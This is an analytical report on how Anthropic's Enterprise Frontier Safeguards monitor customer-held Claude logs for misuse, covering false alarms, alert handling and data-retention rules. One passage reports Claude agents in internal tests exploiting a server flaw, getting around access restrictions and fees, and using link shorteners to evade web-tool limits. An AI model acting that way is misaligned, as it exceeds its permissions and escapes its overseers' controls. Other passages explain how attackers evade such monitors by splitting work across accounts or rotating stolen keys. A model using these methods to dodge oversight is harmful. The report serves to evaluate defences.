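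The multiplication is valid only if the requests are independent, meaning that among honest accounts, and likewise among misused ones, one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests are not independent. A bank employee whose job is to test the bank's defenses may ask dozens of questions about breaking into software in a week, and the job explains all of them. Suppose the twenty requests came from four work assignments, and each assignment should count only once. The odds would rise about fivefold, to a probability of 0.05%. A monitor that treated all twenty requests as independent would overstate the risk by a factor of about 500.

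Dependence between requests can also make a combination more alarming than its parts. Many people ask for a summary of a company's staff directory or a draft of a password-reset email. When someone who doesn't work for the company uses one account to ask for both, the combination suggests an attempt to trick the company's staff.

Attackers can hide misuse among ordinary requests. In the example, twenty requests that are each 1.5 times as likely under normal work as under misuse would exactly cancel the evidence from the twenty suspicious ones. Someone with a stolen key doesn't need to add ordinary requests, because the owner is already sending them. The political hacker in Anthropic's September report built a tool that rotated among stolen keys, which let the hacker's traffic blend in with the owners' traffic.

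### Deciding which requests belong together

A monitor has to work out which requests come from the same person or project before it can add up the evidence. A company may send thousands of employees' requests through one API key, and one attacker may use several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a paper that offers a test for such defenses, assumes that the defender can track each user by a stable account or identifier, but acknowledges that attackers may change accounts to avoid being tracked.

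*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests the harder case, in which an attacker spreads the work over different accounts. The researchers used 50 attack tasks and mixed in 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They compared an ordinary monitor with one that could also draw on related sessions from other accounts:

- The linking monitor caught 85.0% of attack campaigns, and the ordinary one 68.3%.
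- It wrongly refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. To catch as many campaigns, the ordinary monitor would have had to do so in 9.01%.
- On the paper's measure of how many harmful steps attackers complete before detection, the figure fell from 37.2 to 25.4.

This is good evidence, from a test with known answers, that linking helps, but the gain is moderate. The ordinary monitor found two-thirds of the campaigns without linking requests, and the linking monitor still missed 15%, even though the researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. They conclude that the method "helps to catch but does not solve" this kind of misuse.

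EFS may also be unable to connect suspicious activity at one company with activity at another. Each customer's record sits in that customer's own storage, and Anthropic has not explained whether the monitor can make connections across these records. If it cannot, an intruder who rotated among keys from five companies would leave only part of the pattern in each record. Anthropic could connect the activity more easily if it held all five records itself, so customer custody may make some misuse harder to detect. The disadvantage would be small if the monitor could pass along a few technical details, such as the network addresses behind an attack, without moving any customer's text.

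### Could summaries or risk scores replace the text?

A monitor must store something to link requests, but it doesn't need the full text. In the invented example, it could keep one number for each account, multiply that number by 1.5 after each request and discard the request, with the same result. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, so it could build a crude running score without storing prompts.

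Monitors can detect several other warning signs with little or no text from the requests. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate that a simple counter can measure. A monitor could spot best-of-N jailbreaking by storing a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that is similar for similar texts. A sudden change in the location or hours of use may indicate a stolen key.

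Scores work badly when the danger comes from a combination of requests. The staff directory and the password-reset email might each add almost nothing to a running total, and the total wouldn't show how they were connected. A written summary would preserve more. OpenAI has tried this in ChatGPT, where a specialized model writes short, temporary notes about earlier conversations that may be relevant to safety. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for both relevance and accuracy. Safe responses on one model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm.

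Those results show that short notes can carry useful warnings from one conversation to another, but they are weaker evidence that notes would help detect a disguised cyberattack. Someone in crisis often gives signs that a summarizer can recognize at the time, whereas an attacker who splits a task well gives the summarizer nothing that seems worth recording. The summaries would also need protection, because a summary of a privileged legal document can reveal what a law firm must keep secret.

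The advantage of keeping full text is clearest after someone discovers a problem. A company that learns a thief has been using its key for three weeks can read what the thief asked Claude to do. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 campaign after first noticing it, which would have been much harder if the earlier exchanges had been deleted. Investigators can also check an alert against the original words, which they cannot do if only a score was kept.

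Anthropic's argument for storing full text is strong for investigating misuse and weaker for detecting it. Detection does require keeping some data from one request to the next, as Anthropic claims. But the company has not published a comparison of how much misuse a monitor would catch with full text, with summaries and with scores, so it is unclear how much data detection needs and whether it needs 30 days of complete conversations.

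### No published error rates

Anthropic has not published what share of real misuse the EFS monitor catches, how often it flags legitimate work or how long it takes to detect an attack.

Anthropic's published figures do not show how accurately it detects misuse. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total does not show how many abusers it missed or how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic also said that Fable 5's real-time safeguards would intervene in under 5% of sessions, but that figure does not measure how often they are right. The threat reports describe operations that Anthropic found, and at least one of those investigations began with a tip from outside researchers at INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

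Customers also can't apply the numbers from the experiment on linked sessions to EFS, because the monitor in that experiment refused requests as they arrived, while EFS raises alerts for a security team. At a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day, a 4.30% false-alarm rate would produce 430 alerts daily, so Anthropic presumably sets a much higher threshold for alerts and accepts that the monitor will miss more misuse.

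Ordinary use of EFS will not quickly produce a reliable detection rate, because serious misuse should be rare among banks and hospitals and nobody can count the cases that both the monitor and the customer missed. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting simulated attacks in realistic business traffic and publishing how many the monitor found, how quickly it found them, and how many legitimate conversations it flagged.

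## What an alert contains, and who acts on it

When the EFS monitor finds signs of misuse in a customer's stored record, it sends the customer an alert called a Safety Case. The name is confusing because safety engineers already use "safety case" to mean a structured argument that a system is safe. The customer's security team then has to work out whether anything is wrong and what to do about it.

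### From the alert to the conversation

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. The security team can collect it from the company's cloud storage or fetch it through an API. The team can also feed the alerts into its security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers warnings from the company's servers, laptops and networks. An analyst might then see a Safety Case next to a warning about a login from an unfamiliar country.

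Pogorelec does not list the fields of a Safety Case. To be useful without the text of the conversation, a Safety Case would need at least the type of misuse suspected, the times of the requests, the account or API key that sent them, and a reference to the right files. A short explanation of the pattern would also help, but a detailed one would reveal some of the conversation. "Possible cyberattack preparation, 14 requests over three days" reveals little. An explanation that named a company the bank's client was secretly planning to buy would reveal the deal to everyone with access to the alerts.

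Many people can see a company's SIEM alerts, sometimes including an outside firm that watches them overnight, which is a good reason to leave the text out. But an analyst can then rarely dismiss an alert without opening the record.

Suppose the monitor flags the bank engineer who asked Claude to find a bug in the payment software. The bank could handle the alert like this:

1. An analyst sees the Safety Case in the SIEM and notes the account, the times and the file reference.
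2. Someone with permission to open the files and use the encryption key retrieves the flagged exchanges from the bank's storage.
3. The analyst reads them in order and compares them with records that only the bank has, such as the engineer's job, the work order for the bug and the location of the login.
4. The analyst closes the alert or opens an investigation. If there is an investigation, the analyst saves a copy of the exchanges before the bank's deletion schedule removes them.

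The second step can cause delays. If the bank lets only two people read the record and both are asleep, an alert about a three-hour intrusion may wait until the intrusion is over. Giving ten people access would speed up the response but let more people read the bank's most sensitive work.

### Why regulated companies wanted their own reviewers

Anthropic's customers objected to having outsiders review flags, but they did not ask the company to drop human review. Anthropic wrote in September that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

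For a law firm, the problem is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from use in court. Showing those communications to an outsider can forfeit the protection, and the decision to give it up belongs to the client, not the firm. An Anthropic employee who opened a flagged conversation to check for hacking might find a client's private account of the facts in a lawsuit.

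A bank advising on a merger has information that would move share prices if it got out. Anyone who learns of the merger early is barred from trading on it, so banks keep lists of the people who know and check their trades. A bank can do this with its own staff but has little power over a reviewer at Anthropic.

Some security analysts won't be cleared to read the flagged exchanges, though Anthropic says its customers' teams are "already trained and cleared for that work." Banks separate the staff who work on mergers from everyone else, and law firms keep lawyers who have acted for the other side away from the case. A security analyst may have no more right to read about a deal than an Anthropic employee does. The customer may need to choose reviewers by subject, or ask someone on the deal to read the exchanges and tell the security team only whether they show misuse.

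When a company builds Claude into a product for law firms, it holds the Claude account, but the sensitive documents belong to the law firms' clients. If the alerts go to that company, its security staff are outsiders too. Anthropic did not explain in its September announcement who would receive the alerts in such cases.

The customer's own reviewers know things that Anthropic's cannot, such as whether the engineer's manager asked for the work. But they see activity at only one company. A bank analyst who finds an odd script in a flagged conversation may not realize that the group behind it used the same script against four other banks the week before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who gather leads from their own detection tools, outside partners and public sources, and try to identify who is behind an operation.

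### How many alerts would be false

An invented example shows how much work the alerts could create. Suppose a large company's staff and software have 1,000,000 sessions with Claude in a month, and 10 of them involve real misuse. The monitor detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless sessions. If each flagged session produces one alert, the company receives:

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

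false alerts = 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

Only about one alert in twelve is real, even though the monitor wrongly flags just one harmless session in 10,000, because harmless sessions outnumber real cases of misuse by about 100,000 to 1. The monitor also misses one real case.

The company would receive about five alerts each working day. If an analyst needs two hours to check each one, the month's alerts would take 218 hours, more than a full-time job. The analyst would spend 200 of those hours on false alarms. Investigating the nine real cases would take extra time.

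The workload would change with how readily the monitor raises alerts. The first row below is for a more sensitive monitor and the third is for a less sensitive one. The figures in both rows are also invented.

| Monitor | Real cases detected | Harmless sessions flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 2,020 |
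| As in the example | 9 of 10 | 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 218 |
| Less sensitive | 6 of 10 | 0.001% | 10 | 38% | 32 |

A busy security team might well prefer the last row, which saves 186 hours a month but misses three more cases. If a missed case is an attack on another company, that company bears the harm, not the customer. Anthropic may therefore want a more sensitive monitor than some of its customers do. Neither its September announcement nor Pogorelec mentions a setting that would let customers choose the sensitivity.

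Many companies would have no real misuse in a typical month, so at the example's error rate, all 100 of their alerts would be false. An analyst who has closed that many false alarms in a row is likely to read the next alert less carefully. If tired analysts at the example company wrongly closed one in three real alerts, the company would act on six of its ten cases, or 60%, even though the monitor detected 90%.

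The real workload could be lighter, because one Safety Case may cover several sessions. False alarms also probably cluster among people whose jobs involve alarming questions, and an analyst who knows the bank's security testers could clear most of their alerts in minutes. The bank still should not exempt the testers entirely, because anyone who stole one of their keys could then work undisturbed.

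Under the ordinary 30-day arrangement, reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud provider do much of this sorting. Help Net Security pointed out in September that with EFS, the customer is responsible for the queue of alerts. A large bank already has people watching for threats around the clock, but a small law firm may have nobody to assign.

Customers could help Anthropic improve the monitor by reporting whether each alert was real. Anthropic could then calculate the share of false alarms without seeing any conversations. It would not learn about the cases the monitor missed, and it could not use the flagged text to train a better classifier because EFS does not allow that.

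### A stolen key, an employee and an agent

EFS relies on the company that receives an alert wanting to stop the misuse. Usually it will.

If a thief is using the company's API key, the company is paying for the thief's usage and may have an intruder in its other systems. Its security team can revoke the key in minutes without waiting for Anthropic, then read the record to see what the thief was doing. A thief who had also broken into the company's cloud storage could delete the Safety Cases there before anyone saw them. The company can reduce that risk by having its SIEM fetch alerts through the API as soon as they appear and keep its own copies.

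Once the company has revoked the stolen key, it has less reason to do more. It may have to tell regulators and clients about the theft. If the thief used the company's account to attack other organizations, they would want to know too, but telling them could lead to a lawsuit. The company could therefore end the misuse without telling the victims.

Large companies are used to dealing with employee misconduct. They can suspend an employee's login, ask for an explanation and check it against other records, whereas Anthropic could only close the account. If an engineer at a bank uses Claude to break into the bank's payroll system, the bank will want to act because it is the victim. If the engineer uses the bank's account to break into a former partner's phone, the bank may prefer to let the engineer resign quietly rather than go to the police.

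An alert about an employee can also reach the wrong person, because the suspect may work on the security team or be the executive in charge of it. Sending every Safety Case to two people who report to different managers would make it harder for either of them to suppress one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behavior that might set off an alert about an AI agent. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. They occurred during its own tests and internal work, so they do not show how often customers'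 agents do the same.

A company whose agent behaved like this could stop it and take away some of its permissions, and would have an obvious reason to if the agent had damaged the company's own database. If the agent had broken into someone else's server, the company would have to decide whether to tell the owner, who might never notice the intrusion. Some of the websites in Anthropic's cases belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organizations publicly, partly because they asked it not to. A customer might not tell anyone if it had no reputation for openness to protect.

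Anthropic needs to know about these cases too, because a customer that restricts its own agent leaves the flaw in Claude, where it could affect other companies. To fix the model, Anthropic's engineers would probably need to see the exchanges that led to the mistake, and under EFS they would have to ask the customer for them. The customer might refuse, especially if the two companies disagreed about who was at fault.

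### When the customer is the misuser

Anthropic's investigators usually review suspicious activity, try to establish who is responsible and ban the accounts involved. Under EFS, the customer does the review. If the customer's managers ordered the misuse, the alert goes to people who already know about it and want it to continue. They can close the alert as a false alarm, and because they control the storage, they may also be able to delete the evidence.

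Criminals might set up a company for this purpose. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for a security firm, and a more patient group could register a real one, though the firm would have to pass Anthropic's eligibility check for EFS. The banks and hospitals that EFS was built for are unlikely to be fronts, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic checks newer and smaller applicants.

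An honest company could cause the same problem by disagreeing about what counts as misuse. For example, a security firm hired after a theft might break into the thieves' server to recover its client's files. The firm may consider this a service to the victim, though it would be illegal in many countries. Its reviewers could read the flagged exchanges, see work their managers had approved, and sincerely report a false alarm.

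One customer in Anthropic's September announcement praised EFS for giving it control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected." That control is useful to a bank whose key has been stolen, but if the customer itself is misusing the model, someone else has to be able to step in. Real-time classifiers can still refuse individual requests, but any further action depends on what Anthropic or the cloud provider knows about the alert and what it can do about it.

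### Who else sees the alert

Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic sees Safety Cases. Anthropic wrote in September that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there." Help Net Security took this to mean that nobody at Anthropic reads them. But Abdullahi, writing after the beta opened on November 23, reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and "reports back to Anthropic."

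Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic's promise that its staff will not review conversations covers prompts and responses, and a Safety Case contains neither. Anthropic could therefore keep a list of alerts, and even let employees read it, without breaking that promise. Where Anthropic runs the monitor, its systems must handle each alert at least briefly to create it. Neither its September announcement nor Pogorelec's report states whether Anthropic keeps a copy afterward.

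On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitor and keeps the data in its own environment, so Amazon or Google would be the company able to see the alerts. Anthropic probably doesn't receive them automatically. AWS promises not to share prompts and responses with model developers, but that would not prevent it from passing on an alert that contained neither. It is unclear whether a Bedrock customer would report back to Amazon, Anthropic or both.

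### Whether the customer must respond

Abdullahi describes reporting back as part of how EFS works, but that doesn't show that customers must do it. Anthropic mentions no deadline for reviewing an alert and no penalty for ignoring one in its September announcement, *Covered Models* or *API and data retention*. Such terms may be in its contracts with customers.

A firm duty to report an outcome for every Safety Case within, say, three days would help most with careless customers, who could no longer leave cases unopened. It would help less if the company itself were the misuser, because it could lie in its report, and Anthropic could not check the answer without seeing the conversation or getting evidence from elsewhere.

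### Whether Anthropic can suspend an account without reading it

Anthropic can close an account without reading the customer's conversations. It says it keeps classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR) "in order to enforce our Usage Policy," its rules on what customers may do with Claude, so it already plans to enforce those rules where it has no stored prompts.

Anthropic states its powers most clearly for transitional ZDR, the temporary option for customers waiting to move to EFS. In *Covered Models*, it says that its Usage Policy and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and that it may withdraw the option in response to misuse. That passage does not extend these powers to EFS, though it would be strange for Anthropic to give them up when customers move. A customer that lost transitional ZDR might also keep its account under the ordinary 30-day arrangement, so withdrawal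 is milder than suspension. For customers on Bedrock or Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider might have to act.

A company that can suspend an account still needs good evidence that the account was misused. At the false-alarm rate in the invented example, a company that suspended an account after every alert would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A hospital could lose a tool that its staff use all day because one researcher asked about a virus. Waiting for several alerts on the same account would help less than it seems, because a legitimate security team could set off the monitor every week.

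Anthropic could get better evidence without reading every flagged conversation itself. It could ask a customer it suspects of misuse for permission to review a few flagged exchanges, or require a report from an outside lawyer or auditor whom both sides trust. If the customer refused both, Anthropic could end that customer's access to Covered Models. Anthropic proposed none of these measures in its September announcement. They would work only if Anthropic, or the cloud provider acting with it, knew about the alerts and the customer had to preserve exchanges once the monitor flagged them.

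Anthropic may already have another source of evidence. If its two-year exception for flagged content extends to EFS, it could hold its own copy of the most suspicious exchanges, which a dishonest customer could not delete. But a false alarm could leave Anthropic holding a law firm's privileged documents for two years, which is what the firm joined EFS to avoid.

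## Whether the 30-day requirement still applies

Anthropic describes EFS as a form of zero data retention (ZDR), yet Bloomberg has reported that customers must still keep their data for 30 days. Both can be true, because under EFS Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no lasting copy of a customer's prompts and responses, but the customer has to keep one. The evidence for this reading is good, although the 30-day figure for the customer's copy comes from Bloomberg. Anthropic has published it only as a general rule for Covered Models.

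### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's first report came on August 20, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced EFS, and cited one unnamed source. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, Bloomberg said that Anthropic planned to keep requiring enterprise customers to retain data for 30 days when they used its most advanced models, but to let them store it on their own cloud infrastructure. On the same day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm on X that customers would hold the data, but not how long they would have to keep it. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him as saying that a customer's data would sit "in infrastructure you own and control", with automated systems doing the monitoring.

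The September announcement did not specify how long data must be stored. Anthropic wrote that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", and mentioned 30 days only when describing the June rule.

Bloomberg covered the subject again on November 23, when the beta opened. Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the Bloomberg article, says customers must still store data for 30 days but can keep it in their own cloud and hold the encryption keys themselves. So Bloomberg appears to have reported that the requirement still applies to the product as launched.

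Kommersant's second-hand, Russian-language summary seems unlikely to have carried the 30-day figure over from the June rule by mistake, because it describes that rule separately and adds details about the new system. It reports that Anthropic's software scans the stored data for cyberattacks every 15 minutes, and that Anthropic receives only a signal of a possible threat, without the text of the prompts. The web address of Bloomberg's article also contains the words "zero data retention policy", so Bloomberg seems to have used the ZDR label and the 30-day figure for the same product.

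The 15-minute interval suggests that the monitor is faster than Anthropic's descriptions implied. At that rate, it would have run about a dozen times during the three-hour cloud intrusion in Anthropic's September threat report. The mention of a signal suggests that Anthropic learns when the monitor raises an alert, though the signal may reach only Anthropic's automated systems.

Part of Bloomberg's report also follows from the design. The monitor compares requests over a rolling window, so EFS has to require customers to keep some record of them, but that doesn't tell us for how long. The scanning interval affects how soon the monitor can detect something, and the retention period limits how far back it can check. If the window covers the full 30 days, the monitor could check one exchange up to 2,880 times before the customer deletes it.

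### What "zero" refers to

A promise of zero data retention could mean that no record of an exchange exists, that the provider doesn't hold the record, or that the provider's systems can't read it. The three Covered Model arrangements differ on these points.

| Arrangement | Must a stored record exist? | Does the provider hold it? | Can the provider's systems read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 30-day rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
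| EFS | Yes | No, once the transfer is complete | Yes |
| Transitional ZDR | No | No | There is no record to read |

Under EFS, "zero data retention" means only that the provider doesn't hold the record. A bank that uses Claude could truthfully tell a client that its AI supplier keeps no lasting copy of the documents the bank submits, apart from the exceptions for flagged content and legal duties. But the bank itself keeps a copy, and the supplier's monitoring software works by reading it.

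Anthropic can defend the label because Legacy ZDR was also a promise only about Anthropic's storage, and Anthropic still keeps that promise, as worded, under EFS. Companies with Legacy ZDR could choose to log every prompt on their own servers and keep the logs private. Under EFS, however, customers must keep a log and let an automated system read it.

### A prompt sent on December 1, 2026

Suppose the bank's engineer sends the payment software to Claude Fable 5.2 on December 1, 2026. In all three arrangements, real-time classifiers check the request while Claude works on it. The arrangements differ in what happens to the text afterward.

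By default, if the bank buys Claude directly, Anthropic stores the code and Claude's answer, runs automated checks on them and deletes them around December 31. If the bank uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores them instead. AWS's *Data retention* says AWS keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days and that its staff may review them.

Anthropic can keep its copy past December 31, but its help pages give different reasons. *Covered Models* makes exceptions for data that is "subject to a safety investigation" or that the law requires Anthropic to keep. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* makes one for anything Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. Someone presumably has to open an investigation, while software can flag a conversation in a moment. If a flag is enough, a false alarm about the engineer's question could let Anthropic keep the bank's code until December 2028, because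 it allows itself up to two years for flagged material. Anthropic expects such cases to be rare, and in June it promised deletion after 30 days in "almost all cases", as PYMNTS reported.

Under EFS, the exchange goes to the bank's own storage, where the monitor scans it along with the bank's other recent traffic. According to Bloomberg, the bank has to keep it until December 31. After that, the bank can delete it or keep it longer, since Anthropic has not published an upper limit.

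The bank now has most of the legal duties. If someone sues the bank over a payment error on December 20, its lawyers may have to stop the automatic deletion to preserve the exchange as evidence. The same applies if the bank's security team is investigating an alert. Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether the two-year exception covers EFS. If it does, the provider might still hold a separate copy of flagged text.

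**Transitional ZDR.** Once Claude has answered, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider stores the exchange. If the bank discovers on December 15 that a thief had the engineer's login, it can check only its own logs, assuming it kept any. Anthropic would still have its classifier results, but those don't include what the thief typed.

Anthropic says that even for ZDR customers, it may store text to meet a legal duty or to fight misuse. Under any of the three arrangements, it could therefore keep a copy of a request that looks dangerous enough.

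### When transitional ZDR ends

Transitional ZDR is the only one of the three that requires no stored record, and it is temporary. Anthropic offers it to eligible customers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but does not list the Mythos models. It covers a company's internal business applications. Some companies with products built on Claude may also extend it to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic.

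In *Covered Models*, Anthropic says only that the option lasts for "a limited time" and that it may change or withdraw it. AWS says Bedrock customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) have zero data retention (ZDR) through December 31, 2026, after which it will keep all their traffic to the Fable models for up to 30 days. The change would not affect earlier prompts, because AWS would have no copies of them.

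AWS published the December 31 end date when only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were available and customer-owned storage was still a plan. Its later retention page covers Fable 5.2 and says EFS-eligible customers receive ZDR, but gives no new end date. Customers should assume the December 31 date still stands unless AWS tells them otherwise.

What a Bedrock customer notices on January 1 may depend on a setting it chose months earlier. Each account has a retention mode, and AWS explains how Bedrock treats each one. If AWS simply withdraws ZDR from an account, its general rules imply the following:

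- With the mode set to "none", Bedrock will reject requests to the Fable models, because those models require retention. The bank keeps its privacy, but its software stops working.
- With the mode set to "aws_review", requests will go through as before, but AWS will begin storing them and its staff may review them. Nobody at the bank has to change anything for this to happen.

The second outcome is easy to overlook. A company that set "aws_review" to use Fable 5, and later qualified for ZDR, may never have changed it back. While the company has ZDR, AWS stores nothing in any mode. Once the approval lapses, the old setting counts as permission to retain data. The mode also applies separately in each AWS region, so the same company could find Claude blocked in Frankfurt while its data is retained in Virginia.

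A customer that wants to avoid both outcomes needs EFS working by the end of the year. The beta opened on November 23, which left 38 days, and many banks avoid changing their systems in late December. Anthropic says EFS ZDR applies only once a customer's setup has taken effect, so submitting a request is not enough.

Transitional ZDR is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the June rule. The company called 30-day retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, then let some customers use the same models for months without it. Perhaps it judged that banks and other established companies were unlikely to misuse Claude. That judgment is reasonable for deliberate misuse by the customer, but it does little to address stolen credentials. A large company's account is attractive to thieves, and their requests would leave no record to compare.

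Anthropic may have accepted a short period of weaker monitoring to avoid losing these customers, especially after OpenAI said in August that it would keep offering ZDR. The provider can still act on other evidence. AWS says that if it suspects abuse, it may email customers to ask how they use the service, and may suspend those who don't reply.

### "At least" and "up to" 30 days

In *Covered Models*, Anthropic says that prompts and responses are kept for "at least 30 days", while AWS says "up to 30 days". Taken literally, both statements are true only if the data is kept for exactly 30 days.

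Anthropic probably states a minimum because it is setting a condition for using the models, and the words "at least" also leave room for its exceptions. AWS states a maximum, probably to reassure customers about how long it will hold their data. In practice, both probably mean that a program deletes the copy after 30 days. Anthropic writes "for 30 days" on its other help page.

The difference could still matter in a contract. AWS could delete the bank's prompt after ten days without breaking its promise, but a monitor looking for a campaign spread over three weeks would miss the beginning. A customer that reads "at least 30 days" has no promise that its data will be deleted by day 31. It should ask for a written maximum and a list of what can extend it.

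The Stack reported on September 1 that EFS customers would store data in their own cloud "under their own retention policies". It attributed this to Anthropic's blog post, but the post doesn't use that phrase. Anthropic wrote that customers wanted their data under their own "encryption keys, access policies, and audit logging", and that they could control storage and management. The Stack may have read more into that than Anthropic meant. If customers could choose any retention period, the 30-day requirement would be gone. But The Stack's statement would also be correct if customers could keep data for longer than 30 days but not for less.

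Anthropic's documentation doesn't settle whether the 30-day requirement still applies under EFS. *API and data retention* says that the requirement "applies wherever Covered Models are offered" and that eligible organizations can use those models under EFS ZDR, with the data going to the customer's storage. *Covered Models* describes EFS as an option to keep "retained monitoring data" in the customer's cloud, which sounds like the same 30 days of data in a different place. Neither page gives a minimum retention period for the customer's copy, and neither does the September announcement. Anthropic may state one in its contracts or setup instructions.

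Suppose a law firm set its storage to delete everything after seven days. If Anthropic enforces a 30-day minimum, the monitor could detect that older files were missing, and Anthropic could warn the firm or block its access. If Anthropic doesn't enforce one, the firm would have a much smaller archive to protect, but the monitor would lose about three-quarters of its history. A firm with highly sensitive clients might prefer this. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Anthropic doesn't permit such early deletion, but a customer should ask Anthropic before setting a deletion schedule.

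### Custody or zero retention

Critics objected to the label before Anthropic announced EFS. On August 26, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that the reported plan would give companies custody without restoring ZDR, because the copy would still be mandatory and sensitive prompts would still be stored somewhere. The article advised companies not to treat the plan as equivalent to ZDR until Anthropic had published its rules on deletion, access, metadata and investigations. Anthropic has since explained much of the access model, but its pages still don't include the deletion rule for the customer's copy.

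MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* focuses on access and says companies can store their own Claude data "but Anthropic still reads it." That fairly describes the automated monitor on Anthropic's own platform, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that Anthropic's staff read the conversations.

Anthropic invited some of this criticism by overstating the privacy that EFS offers. In its launch material for Fable 5.1, it said that EFS provides "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But EFS customers must keep an archive, which companies with Legacy ZDR could choose not to have. Anthropic was more careful in its September announcement of EFS, where it said that the system combines "the privacy of zero data retention" with monitoring, but this wording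 also suggests that customers give up nothing.

The headlines also varied. Willing wrote that Anthropic had dropped the requirement, which was true in September for customers with transitional ZDR but does not describe EFS. Bonifacic wrote in November that Anthropic had softened the policy, which fits the launched product better. In the article, Willing separates retention from location and advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. Those questions apply to EFS. For example, an alert contains no prompt but can reveal that a named company's account was under suspicion on a particular day.

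Anthropic's best reply is that most of its customers could not accept a copy of the logs held by Anthropic. EFS spares them much of the work of adding a supplier that holds sensitive data. Statements from two customers in the September announcement suggest they understood that the logs would still be kept, but in their own accounts. The payments company Stripe spoke of "retaining conversation logs in Stripe's AWS environment", and FIS, which supplies software to banks, of "keeping retained data in our own account".

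Anthropic chose to quote these companies, so they don't show how many others wanted no record at all. Popular AI relays a comment from a Claude user whose legal team refused to approve Fable 5 because ZDR was unavailable. It's unclear from the comment whether the lawyers objected to any copy existing or only to Anthropic holding one. If they objected only to Anthropic holding one, EFS might satisfy them. A firm that had promised clients it would delete their documents as soon as the work was done would still have a problem, because its prompts might contain those documents and it would have to keep the prompts for up to another month.

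European privacy law raises a similar difficulty. Willing reports that regulated companies had trouble with the June rule partly because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Keeping the data in an approved account helps with the transfer to a new supplier, but the GDPR also limits how long a company can keep personal data and gives people a right to ask for its deletion. A European insurer using EFS would itself have to justify keeping the data for 30 days. If a customer asked it to erase a claim file on day five, the insurer would need to decide whether security monitoring was a good enough reason to keep the copy in the EFS record.

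Some large companies remained cautious after the September announcement. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* linked the restrictions to worries about customers' intellectual property. Such worries fit the reply that custody was the main obstacle, since a company responsible for its customers' designs or data has good reason to keep them away from another supplier. But the report is weak evidence about EFS, because its headline refers to advanced AI models in general and EFS did not open to customers until more than two months later. A better test will come in 2027, when customers that now have transitional ZDR must choose between keeping the record themselves, letting a provider keep it, and going back to older Claude models that can still be used without any record.

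## How the design compares with other ways of monitoring private data

An AI company can monitor business customers for misuse without a system like EFS. It can keep the logs itself, as under Anthropic's June rule, or check each request as it arrives and store nothing. OpenAI previewed a fourth approach, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, 2026, the day before Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan. PSP is closer to EFS than the early coverage suggested, but it stores fewer exchanges and gives OpenAI a clearer role when something looks wrong.

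### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) also relies on a 30-day record, although Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* both contrasted it with Anthropic's 30 days of logs in August. OpenAI described the system only in outline. The storage details come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the consultancy Convective summarizes OpenAI's implementation guide.

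Suppose the bank's engineer pastes the payment software into an OpenAI model instead of Claude:

1. The model reads the code and answers, and OpenAI's existing checks assess that exchange by itself.
2. If a safety classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
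3. The record expires after 30 days. The bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

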